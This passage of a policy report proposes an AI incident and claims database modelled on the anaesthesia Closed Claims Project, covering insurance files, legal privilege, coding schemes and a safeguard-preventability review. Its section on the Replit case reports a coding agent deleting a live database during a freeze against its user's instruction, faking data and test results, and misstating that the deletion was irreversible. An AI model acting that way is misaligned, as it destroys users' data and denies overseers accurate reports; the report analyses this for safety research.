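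Many of these lawsuits would be of little use for studying safeguards. Patent claims made up 11.9% of Gallagher Re's total and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which in this count means privacy violations and misuse of personal data. A copyright suit over training data usually concerns something the company did on purpose, not a failure that a safeguard could have caught. A project would need to exclude such claims, much as the ASA excluded claims for dental damage.

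Most of the cases are also recent. With growth of 137% in the last year, roughly half of the lawsuits in the count must date from 2025. Anaesthesia claims reached the database about five years after the injury. If AI claims take as long, a project that accepted only closed claims would have few to study before 2030.

#### Losses that insurers will not cover

An insurer investigates a claim because it may have to pay. American insurers are now trying to avoid paying claims that involve AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. The wording can be very broad. For example, W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply the exclusions they have obtained, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

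CSIS reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that covers 14 kinds of AI risk and eight lines of corporate insurance. Policies exclude 90 of the 112 combinations. Some people will sue over these excluded losses, but the defendant and its lawyers, rather than an insurer, will hold the case files. The largest AI developers may also be missing from insurers' archives because they have limited cover or pay claims themselves. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

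#### Losses spread over many kinds of policy

An ASA reviewer could ask a malpractice insurer for its claims against anaesthetists, but no single category of insurance claims covers AI harms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. According to the paper, an invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, while a faked video of an executive may come under crime or cyber insurance. The paper uses the term "silent-AI exposure" for losses that fall under older policies written without AI in mind. Its comparison is based on what insurers say publicly, so it does not show which claims they would pay.

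Insurance lawyers have the same difficulty. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that it was unclear whether general liability or cyber insurance would cover a bodily injury caused by an AI program. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, said that many insurers were quietly treating AI incidents as extensions of cyber, fraud and professional liability risk.

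A project could still find these claims by searching files for the names of AI products, but it would miss every case where nobody recorded that AI was involved. Insurers that sell dedicated AI cover would be easier to start with. They know which of their claims concern AI, and some examine a customer's system before insuring it. Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, pays out when a model performs worse than an agreed level, so its claims ought to contain measurements of the failure. However, this market is small, and its customers are probably more careful than most.

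Confidential settlements make insurers' files even more valuable. When two sides settle privately, outsiders usually see only the complaint, which contains just the claimant's allegations. The insurer's file also records the evidence and how much the insurer paid. The ASA could compare payments for preventable and other injuries because its reviewers had read such files.

### Why companies avoid writing down what went wrong

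McGregor worries about written records of harm because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. An honest internal account of a harm is exactly what the claimant's lawyers hope to find. As evidence that the danger is growing, McGregor cites a jury's verdict against Meta and Google in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, when about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor thinks many companies collect "incident analogues" instead of records of harm. These include bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

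Litigation can discourage the records McGregor discusses, which a company writes voluntarily before anyone has sued, but it can also produce records, as it did in anaesthesia. The ASA's files existed because of litigation. Without a claim, nobody would have taken sworn testimony or paid experts to review the chart. Anaesthetists had to keep that chart during every operation, before they knew whether anything would go wrong, and people then had to explain it because of the lawsuit. The reviewers read the files after the claim was over, so their notes could not affect it.

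Cyber insurance offers a test of which effect is stronger when a company's computer systems fail. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a company is hacked. The company's lawyers typically hire the technical investigators themselves. They hope this will bring the findings under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, or under a similar protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation.

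Courts have not always accepted this. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a law firm's guide, cites a 2021 ruling against another firm, Clark Hill. The judge found that Clark Hill's real purpose in commissioning its report was to get cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice, so the report was not protected. Many lawyers have responded by making sure no report is written. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that under 5% of cases had a formal report. Several lawyers said they were especially reluctant to have one written if the company's security had been very poor, so the most instructive failures may be the least likely to be documented. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also found that lawyers restricted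 access to the documents that investigators did produce.

Insurers almost never received written findings from the investigations they were paying for. They usually got a telephone call instead, and one broker said that lawyers would not let insurers photograph presentation slides. The insurers accepted this partly because they would also have to pay if a customer lost a lawsuit. A reviewer with access to a cyber insurer's archive might therefore have to reject far more than 27% of the files.

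One insurer tried something close to the ASA's method. After paying a claim, it held a "post-mortem" discussion, hoping that the customer would speak freely once the payout was no longer at stake. According to the underwriter, customers and their lawyers often still withheld information, even at the risk that the insurer would not renew the policy. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that closing a claim may not be enough to get customers to speak freely.

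AI developers may be reluctant to share the file on a settled claim, probably because a claim about software is seldom the only one. An anaesthetic injury harms one patient, and once that patient has settled, the file can do the anaesthetist little further damage. A faulty AI model may have harmed thousands of people in the same way, and after the developer settles with one of them, the others could still use the file. Sharing it is safe for the developer only when all the claims about the same fault have closed, or when the reviewers' notes cannot be traced to the product, which is hard to ensure if the notes have to name the model.

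The comparison with hacking may be too pessimistic in one respect. Most of the breaches described in these interviews probably never led to a lawsuit, so nobody could compel the staff to testify. AI claims that reach sworn testimony may leave better files, as malpractice claims did.

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could help a company fix its product, but investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers often garbled technical recommendations when passing them on. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation whether or not lawyers run it, and in exchange requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. This would be much better for a database, since reviewers need that evidence more than they need the company's assessment of itself.

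### A federal database with two tracks

CSIS proposes a national AI incident database at NIST with a voluntary and a mandatory track. The voluntary track would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and the person reporting gets limited protection from enforcement action. CSIS thinks that companies would report routine AI incidents on similar terms and that NIST could start without new legislation.

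The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which companies are least likely to report voluntarily. The track would probably need a law to set the reporting threshold and deadline. The same law could protect the reports from discovery and freedom-of-information requests.

The voluntary track looks weaker than its aviation model. The Federal Aviation Administration can promise pilots some leniency because it is the body that would punish them. NIST does not punish AI companies, and they mainly fear lawsuits from private citizens, which NIST cannot prevent. If McGregor is right about discovery, the voluntary track needs legal protection from Congress as much as the mandatory one does. Without that protection, it might still attract reports of near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

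CSIS also argues that AI incidents should be easier for companies to share than cyber incidents, because a report that a chatbot invented a medical billing code, unlike a report of an unpatched security hole, does not help attackers. That is true of many AI failures, but the lawyers in the cyber study worried mostly about plaintiffs, and a report of an invented billing code could still help a plaintiff.

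CSIS wants the database mainly so that insurers can estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. Short, standardised reports might be enough for that, but a reviewer needs a much fuller account of each case to decide whether a safeguard would have worked. Even a successful federal database would therefore have to let reviewers see the evidence behind some of its reports.

### What an AI claim file would need to hold

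The ASA's reviewers relied on the anaesthetic chart for the order of events and on the statements for what people had thought at the time. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between technical records and records of how the organisation ran the system. Building on their list, a file that lets a reviewer judge safeguards would contain:

- the exact version of the model, with the date of its last update, since a later version may not repeat the failure
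- the instructions it was working from, including the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages it had read
- logs of its output and, if it could act by itself, of each action with the time
- the deployer's settings, such as what the system had permission to do, which filters were on and what had changed since launch
- the safeguards in place, whether they were working, what they registered and who saw the result
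- what people did with the output, what harm followed, and how the claim ended.

In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the firm's filing shows the errors but not how they got past its staff. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone had looked up the authorities and, if so, whether they used an AI system to do it. Without this, "somebody should have checked" is only a guess, because the reviewer can't tell whether the safeguard was missing or was in place and failed.

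No single party is likely to have everything on the list. The deployer knows its own settings and what its staff did, but the developer may be the only one who knows which version of the model was running. Liability contracts tend to make the deployer responsible for the claim, so the deployer's insurer will often hold the file without the developer's information. Some of the material is also private. A chat log in a medical case may reveal more about the patient than the hospital chart does, which is a good reason to copy the ASA's practice of reading files on site and taking away only an anonymous record.

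A hospital keeps its charts for years whether or not anyone complains, but a company may delete its logs within weeks, partly to protect its users' privacy. A project that waits for claims to close, as the ASA did, could begin collecting evidence years after the most useful logs were deleted. It would need insurers to agree in advance to ask both the deployer and the developer to preserve the logs on the day a claim comes in.

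## Designing the form on which each case is coded

After the ASA's reviewers left an insurer's office, the project could count only what they had written on its form. Similarly, anyone building a database of AI harms has to choose its fields before knowing which safeguards people will later ask about.

### The fields of the anaesthesia form

Suppose the hernia patient died because the breathing tube was in the oesophagus. The main entries for this invented case might look like this:

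| Field | What the reviewer entered | Entry for this patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaging event | The mechanism of the injury | Oesophageal intubation |
| Complication | The injury itself | Death |
| Severity | A grade from 0 to 9 | 9 |
| Monitors in use | The devices attached to the patient | Electrocardiograph and blood pressure cuff |
| Standard of care | Whether the care was adequate for its time | Substandard |
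| Payment | The settlement or award, if any | $200,000 |
| Narrative | The events in order | Tube passed; breath sounds heard on both sides; colour normal for four minutes; heart stopped |

The form also covered the patient's characteristics, the operation, and where the events took place.

*Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) defines a complication as the injury that the patient blamed on the anaesthetic, and a damaging event as the mechanism that allegedly caused it. The distinction matters because death can follow from either a tube in the oesophagus or a haemorrhage. A capnometer reveals the misplaced tube, but a bleeding patient needs someone to track and replace the lost blood. If the form had recorded only "death", nobody could have worked out from the counts how many deaths a capnometer might have prevented.

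One mechanism can also produce different injuries. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* describes nine claims in which staff misused oxygen tubing, mostly by improvising a connection, so that oxygen flowed into the lungs but could not easily get out. All nine patients suffered a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and the lung collapses. Four went into cardiac arrest, and three of those died or suffered brain damage. A count of injuries would have put these patients in different categories, even though the right connector might have protected most of them.

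*Closed claims' analysis* (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011) recommends coding both the injury and the damaging event, since injuries show where the harm is and events suggest how to prevent it. The paper reports that no damaging event was found in 10% of the claims from 1990 to 2007. Most of these were nerve injuries that nobody could trace to anything the anaesthetist had done. Without an entry for "no event", reviewers would have had to guess at a mechanism or discard these claims.

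#### Severity, care and payment

The severity scale comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to *Distribution of Injury Severity in MedMal Cases* (2015), a newsletter from the malpractice insurer CRICO. The scale's nine levels, as listed by another insurer, MedPro Group, run from "emotional injury only" through temporary and then permanent injuries to death.

This scale works well for bodily harm but badly for many AI harms. A wrongful arrest or the loss of someone's savings has no obvious place on it, and a lasting mental breakdown could be graded at the bottom as an emotional injury. An AI database would do better to grade each kind of harm on its own scale than to rank lost jobs and broken legs on a single one.

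Reviewers judged the standard of care separately from the injury, so the database can contain a death after good care or a trivial injury after bad care. Payment is a third measure. Posner reports that insurers paid on 64% of claims from the 1970s but only 45% of those from the 1990s, and that the median payment stayed at about $100,000. Because prices rose over that period, the real value of a typical payment fell. An AI form should therefore include the year of any payment, and record the amount as zero when a claim closed without payment.

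#### The narrative

For the gas delivery study, two anaesthetists re-examined 40 claims and decided whether equipment had failed, whether staff had made an error, and whether a routine check of the machine beforehand would have revealed the fault. Without the insurers' files, they must have relied heavily on the reviewers' narratives. They judged that the check would have prevented 14 of the injuries (35%).

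Coders could record both an error and an equipment failure for the same claim. Error alone accounted for 27 claims, equipment failure alone for five, and both together for seven. If coders had been limited to one cause per claim, the share attributed to error could have been anywhere from 68% to 85%, depending on how they classified those seven.

The narratives are limited because details that reviewers left out as unimportant could not be recovered later. For example, ten of the claims involved anaesthesia that was too light, usually because of trouble with the vaporiser that adds the anaesthetic to the gas, but the study could not give the flow rate of fresh gas in these cases.

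### Rules that make the counts add up

For its analyses of death and brain damage, the project gave each claim one primary damaging event, so the categories add up to the number of claims. In Metzner and colleagues' figures for all injuries from 1990 to 2007, nerve blocks and other regional techniques account for 20% of claims, respiratory events for 17%, cardiovascular events for 13%, and so on down to the 10% with no event. All the categories together total 98%, and rounding can explain the missing 2%.

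Coding only one primary event per case leaves out the other events that contributed to the injury. Of eight claims in the gas delivery study that involved the breathing circuit (the hoses and valves between machine and patient), four included a misdiagnosis in which the anaesthetist mistook the difficulty in ventilating for a spasm of the patient's airways. The primary event could be the faulty circuit or the misdiagnosis. Better valves would address the first, and a habit of switching to a hand-squeezed bag would help with the second.

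Shares that must add up to 100% can also mislead. Cheney reports that cardiovascular events rose from 13% of the claims for death and brain damage in the 1970s to 25% in the 1990s. This could happen without any more cardiovascular claims. If 13 of 100 claims are cardiovascular and 48 of the others disappear, the same 13 make up a quarter of the remaining 52. Cheney also suggests that oximeters and capnometers may have led to more accurate diagnoses, which would have moved some events from one category to another. A database should publish the number of cases next to every percentage.

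Another rule is that the project counts only a patient's most severe injury, so death replaces the brain damage that came before it. This prevents anyone from being counted twice, but it can distort a trend. In the gas delivery study, pneumothorax was the main injury in 18% of the claims from 1990 onwards, significantly more than before. When the investigators counted every pneumothorax, even if a worse injury followed, the share had gone from 16% to 25%, a difference that chance could explain. Two-thirds of the earlier patients with a pneumothorax had died or suffered brain damage, and the rule put them under those headings. This implies that pneumothorax was the main injury in only about 5% of the earlier claims, so the rule made a rise of about half look like more than a tripling.

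The project's riskiest rule was to code a monitor as absent if the file did not show whether one was in use. This gives every claim an entry, and the assumption is reasonable for anaesthesia, because an anaesthetist who used an oximeter would normally write its readings on the chart. But suppose 40 of 100 files show that an oximeter was used, 30 show that there was none, and 30 don't mention one. The rule would count 60 patients without an oximeter, when the true number could be as low as 30. Poor records may also go with poor care, which would make the lack of a monitor look more dangerous than it was.

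The same rule would be a serious mistake for AI incidents. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's harmful advice has no particular reason to mention the filters that were running. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes safeguards as unknown when a source doesn't mention them, and 390 of its 487 records lack information on how the controls performed.

A yes-or-no field for whether a monitor was present is too crude and should also allow "present but switched off". The gas delivery study includes five claims in which the anaesthetist failed to turn the ventilator on, usually after a pause. In four of them, someone had disabled the alarms or disconnected the monitors. Coding the monitors as "present" in these four cases would make them look useless, while coding them as "absent" would suggest that the hospital should buy equipment it already has.

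### What the AI schemes record

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify an incident differently, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that almost every entry has basic details, such as a title, date, description and alleged deployer, but most have little else. They put the total at 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

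#### The CSET harm taxonomy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, devised the most detailed of these schemes for describing harm. CSET requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The AI Incident Database's page for an early version, *CSETv0*, shows about 100 coded incidents, 7% of the March total. Coders recorded the type of harm, its severity, the system's autonomy and whether the outcome was accidental.

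Unlike the insurers' scale, the severity scale fails to separate incidents in which a small number of people died from those in which they almost died. It labels both "severe". A separate field distinguishes harm from a near miss, but coders marked it unclear for 44 incidents. Coders enter "false" in the field for lost lives when they have no evidence that anyone died, a rule similar to the one for monitors in the anaesthesia study. This is probably safe for a crash that reporters covered closely, but less so for a faulty medical algorithm.

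CSETv0 also sorts causes into three broad categories. "Specification" means the system did not do what its designer or operator really wanted, "robustness" means it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs, and "assurance" means people could not adequately monitor or control it. Coders chose "assurance" for 16 incidents. This category is the closest thing the scheme has to a field for safeguards, but it doesn't record which control was missing or whether a control was present and failed.

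#### Goals, Methods and Failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) focuses on technical causes. A coder enters what the system was for, such as recognising faces, the technology behind it, and the reason it failed, such as unrepresentative training data. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it. This improves on the anaesthesia form, which records a mechanism the reviewer inferred in the same way as one somebody saw.

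Categories based on technology age quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Categories based on the mechanism of harm probably last longer. Reviewers in 1985 and 2011 could both write "oesophageal intubation", although the equipment had changed a great deal.

#### The MIT taxonomies and the OECD framework

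Two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, are very quick to apply. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts events into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Both were originally lists of risks that might arise, and MIT now uses them in its own tracker of past incidents. They could help a reader find similar cases, but "AI, unintentional, after deployment" must describe a large part of any incident database and gives a reviewer almost no useful information.

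The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework goes further into causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the person reporting enters whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also choose explanations such as human error, misuse or overreliance on the system, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. This is better than requiring a single cause, but it may be too much to ask in a first report, before anyone has investigated.

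| Scheme | Harm | Cause | Safeguards present | Strength of evidence | How much it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSETv0 | Type and severity | Three broad types | No | Only an "unclear" option | About 100 incidents |
| GMF | No | Technical cause | No | "Known" or "potential" | Part of the AI Incident Database |
| MIT taxonomies | Broad domain | Actor, intent and timing | No | No | Part of the AI Incident Database; also MIT's tracker |
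| OECD framework | Type, severity and people affected | Direct or contributing, with details | None in Sidhu and colleagues' account | None in their account | Meant for new reports |

The main obstacle to repeating the ASA's work is that none of the four schemes has a field for safeguards. A researcher could code every incident under all four and still not know which incidents had a working safeguard.

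### One incident coded three ways

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit, whose service builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when it should have changed nothing. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

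The AI Incident Database adds that the agent had reportedly produced fake data and test results. It had also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed the recovery. The mention of a recovery suggests that at least some of the data was restored. However, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, gives permanent data loss as a reason for classifying the event as an incident.

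The AI Incident Database has applied only MIT's scheme to this case. Software classified the case under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The table also shows what a human coder might enter under MIT's causal taxonomy, under CSETv0 and on a claims form adapted for AI.

| Part of the incident | MIT taxonomies | CSETv0 | Adapted claims form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deletion | Lack of capability or robustness; AI, unintentional, after deployment | Accident; high autonomy; any of the three causes | Damaging event: destructive command on a live system without approval |
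| The lost data | No entry | Financial harm, minor or moderate | Complication: loss of business data, permanence disputed |
| The freeze | No entry | Free description only | Safeguard: present as an instruction, did not stop the agent; technical lock unknown |
| The wrong advice about recovery | No entry | Free description only | Contributing event: delayed recovery |
| The evidence | No entry | No entry | Deletion: user's account; agent's reasons: weak |

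Coding the case under MIT's scheme leaves out the freeze, the size of the loss and everything that happened after the deletion. A case in which a self-driving car misread a road sign could receive the same codes.

CSETv0 records more of the harm, but a coder could defend all three of its causes: specification, because the agent acted against its user's wishes; robustness, because it reportedly went wrong after its queries came back empty; and assurance, because nobody stopped it in time. The severity depends on whether the data was recovered, and the scheme cannot record that the sources disagree.

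The adapted form makes the coder ask what the freeze consisted of, which is the most important question for prevention. The agent could ignore an instruction, but its command should have failed if the system had blocked changes to the database. The public accounts suggest the freeze was an instruction, but a coder should mark the technical lock as "unknown" until someone has seen the settings.

That form would also lose information. The count of primary events would leave out the fake test results, which might deserve a separate safeguard. The form would not record the type of model, which GMF would. Without a claim file, the coder would have to enter "unknown" for the standard of care and the payment.

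When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated a statement that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked. The log of commands would be much better evidence than this statement. Coders should not treat the statement like an anaesthetist's in a claim file, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it ran a command, and this agent had already produced false test results.

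### A minimum set of fields

The proposed set below combines the anaesthesia form with the best parts of the AI schemes and leaves out anything a reviewer would not need to judge safeguards.

| Field | Entry | Rule for doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Number of people or organisations harmed | Give a range if nobody knows the number |
| Dates | When the harm began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped | Mark each as known, estimated or unknown |
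| System | Model version, product and task, with developer, deployer and user listed separately | Never enter a product as a party |
| Damaging event | One primary event from a fixed list, plus any contributing events | Allow "none found" and "unknown" as separate entries |
| Harm | Every harm that occurred, with the worst one marked | Keep near misses apart |
| Severity | A grade for each kind of harm, and whether it was temporary or permanent | Grade what happened, not what might have happened |
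| Safeguards | For each one on a list: worked, failed, ignored, switched off, absent or unknown | Silence means "unknown" |
| Standard of care | A separate judgement for each party, by the standards of the time | Leave open if no standard existed |
| Outcome | How any claim ended, the payment and its year | Enter zero only if the claim closed without payment |
| Evidence | For event, harm and safeguards: direct record, a party's account or the coder's inference | Attach the supporting passage |
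| Narrative | The events in order, including what people saw and did | Include conflicting accounts |

The first field is needed because an AI incident, unlike an anaesthesia claim, has no natural size. Mengesha and colleagues used software to search the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 matching entries for 2025 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three covered many users. Counting entries would have given one person's suicide the same weight as a company's estimate for its entire user base.

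The dates also need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template has an "end date" that could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. In the Replit case, the deletion may have taken moments, but SaaStr went without its data for longer.

The fixed list of damaging events will be the hardest part to write, and one list may not be enough. Metzner and colleagues excluded chronic pain treatment, which accounted for 18% of claims by the 2000s, from their detailed breakdown of mechanisms because its injuries happen so differently from those in surgery. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants and an agent that deletes a database probably need separate lists too. A sensible first step would be to code perhaps 50 cases involving one type of system and see how many end up under "other" before distributing the form more widely.

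## Judging whether a known safeguard would have prevented an AI harm

The ASA's reviewers could judge whether a monitor would have prevented an injury, and they didn't have to decide who was to blame to do so. Reviewers of AI harms can ask much the same question, but no AI safeguard is as standardised as a pulse oximeter, so the people running the project first have to specify which safeguards they mean.

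Few people have tried to judge whether a known safeguard would have prevented an AI harm. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", and divide it into reconstructing single events and looking for patterns across many. A preventability review involves both, since reviewers judge each case separately and then count the judgements.

### A dated list and three questions

Reviewers should agree on the list of safeguards before they open any files. A reviewer who thinks up a remedy after reading a case can make almost any harm look preventable. The list should include only safeguards already in use, though, as in the anaesthesia study, they need not have existed when the harm occurred. The list also needs a date, because new safeguards keep appearing. If reviewers add to it, they have to go back over the old files, or the earlier harms will seem less preventable than the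 later ones.

Each entry has to describe something definite. "Human oversight" could mean a person who approves every command or a manager who reads a monthly report, and two reviewers could disagree about whether it would have helped without noticing that they had different things in mind. A short starting list might look like this:

| Safeguard | What it does | Detail the list has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
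| Human approval before an irreversible action | Holds a deletion, payment or court filing until a person agrees | What the person sees, and whether the system can go ahead without an answer |
| Crisis escalation | Passes a conversation with signs of self-harm to a trained person or a helpline | Who receives it, and how quickly |
| Review of whole conversations | Looks for danger that builds up over many messages | How often the check runs, and what happens when it finds something |
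| Confirmation before an armed response | Makes a person check an alarm before police set out | Whether police can still act on an alarm that somebody has cancelled |
| Consent check for images of real people | Refuses to make sexual images of anyone who has not agreed | Which products have to apply it |
| Age check | Keeps children out of products meant for adults | What proof of age the product demands |

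For each safeguard on the list, the reviewer asks three questions about the case:

1. Would the safeguard have revealed the trouble before the harm occurred?
2. Could a person or an automatic control then have acted in time?
3. Would that action have averted the harm?

Each answer is "yes", "no" or "cannot be judged". The safeguard would have prevented the harm if all three answers are "yes", and would not have if any answer is "no". Otherwise, its effect cannot be judged. A case is preventable if at least one safeguard on the list would have prevented the harm, and not preventable if the reviewers have ruled out every one. All other cases count as "cannot be judged".

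It helps to ask separately whether a safeguard would have detected a problem and whether the problem could then have been fixed. In difficult intubations, for example, an oximeter could confirm the problem but not fix it. Similarly, an AI company's software might detect a user's distress on a Saturday night but send the warning to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday. A reviewer who asked only whether the software would have detected the distress would wrongly credit it with preventing the harm. A technical lock is simpler to judge because it detects and blocks a command in one step. Such a lock might have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a live database.

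Reviewers of public reports will often answer "cannot be judged", because the reports rarely describe how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues left safeguard performance out of their statistics on AI agents. If the form allows only "yes" and "no", reviewers will have to guess.

### A review of 1,400 incidents

The closest thing to such a review so far is *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Perez, a law professor, took 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database and asked what had stopped each system and what could have stopped it. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a written procedure. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing interrupted the system or the harm.

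In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Of these, 506 lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system, and 126 lacked the technology. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

Some of these harms may not have been preventable. Perez asked whether someone could have interrupted the system, but an interruption may come too late for the person already harmed. For example, American courts have for years used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Suspending it once researchers had documented its inaccuracy would have protected later defendants, but not those whose scores had revealed the problem.

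Perez's four-point scale also had no option for cases the coders could not judge, although the reports did not always describe events in full. The two models gave the same feasibility rating in only about 60% of incidents. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less reliable, because Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. A coder who gave more weight to the fact that no software can reliably screen out such content in advance would have called many of them technical.

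### What organisations did afterwards

News reports often describe how a company responded to a harm, but the same measure would not necessarily have prevented it. For *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues compiled the largest collection of such responses. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract every response mentioned in 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and found responses in 6,893 of the articles (71%).

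The model then sorted the responses under 32 labels, with up to five for each article. An existing taxonomy from MIT, based on published recommendations for reducing AI risk, supplied 23 of the labels. Popchanovska and colleagues had to add the other nine, which accounted for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels the model assigned (40%). The new labels cover responses such as withdrawing a product, suing, paying compensation and rejecting responsibility, which falls in a category called "Avoidance & Denial".

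Denying responsibility may limit a company's liability, but it doesn't make anyone safer, and compensation helps a victim only after the event. Even a real change to a product may not be the safeguard that was missing. In one example from the collection, a newspaper reported disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, and YouTube's responses included an apology and the removal of more than 50 channels. Removing the channels would have protected children who opened the app later. A reviewer judging whether the harm was preventable would need to know whether anything could have caught the videos before the first child saw them.

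Withdrawing the product is an especially uninformative response. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the chatbot had led to a refund and some loss of public trust. Suspending it earlier would have prevented the harm, but the same is true of any product that causes harm. A reviewer cannot learn from the decision which safeguard would have let the airline keep a chatbot and avoid the mistake.

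Companies also choose their responses under pressure from journalists, courts and customers, often before anyone has established the cause. Despite the question in its title, the study did not measure whether any response made later incidents rarer. It is still a good source of candidates for the list of safeguards, because it shows what organisations have been willing and able to do.

### Three cases from a study of harm to children

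For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. After a pilot, two members of the team coded the incidents independently and settled their differences by discussion. They gave each incident one primary failure mode, the mechanism closest to the harm.

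| Group of failures | Incidents | Share | Most common failure in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

Snap's chatbot My AI is an example of use that breaks the norms of its setting, because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The conversation was ordinary but wrong for that audience. These counts are provisional, since the coders agreed only moderately on failure modes. They also cover only incidents that were reported in the news, and slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely make the news.

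The counts show where coders thought something had gone wrong, but a safeguard would not always have helped there. Jiao and colleagues examine three incidents in more detail and name a remedy for each, but do not ask step by step whether the remedy would have worked. The three questions can be applied to the same incidents.

#### The Almendralejo images

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through group chats. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use. They propose that image generators verify that the person shown has consented.

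An app with a consent check would have detected the request and refused it. That might not have prevented the harm, because the students could have looked for another app. Anaesthesia reviewers never had this problem, since operating theatre staff don't try to evade the capnometer. The reviewers could also assume that whoever used the monitor wanted the patient to live, whereas a company that sells software for undressing people in photographs doesn't want to install a consent check.

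A reviewer should therefore judge the check twice, first as a feature of this one app and then as a rule for all such products. The feature "cannot be judged" without knowing what else the students could have found. The rule would probably have prevented the harm, but only a law that worked across borders could impose it, which Perez would call a legal gap.

Jiao and colleagues say that controls on the user would not help in this case, because the girls in the images never used the app. That seems too strong. The users were schoolchildren, so a strict age check would have kept them out of this app, though not necessarily out of others.

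Removing the images quickly could have limited how far they spread, but it would not have prevented someone from making them. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Perez describes, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the person shown. The form should have a separate entry for safeguards that would have reduced a harm without preventing it.

#### The Character.AI death

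In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot playing a character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues coded the failure as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They recommend safety checks on whole sessions, some visibility for guardians, and mandatory escalation when a user shows signs of self-harm. They argue that every message could have stayed below the safety threshold, so a filter that checked messages one at a time could have missed the danger.

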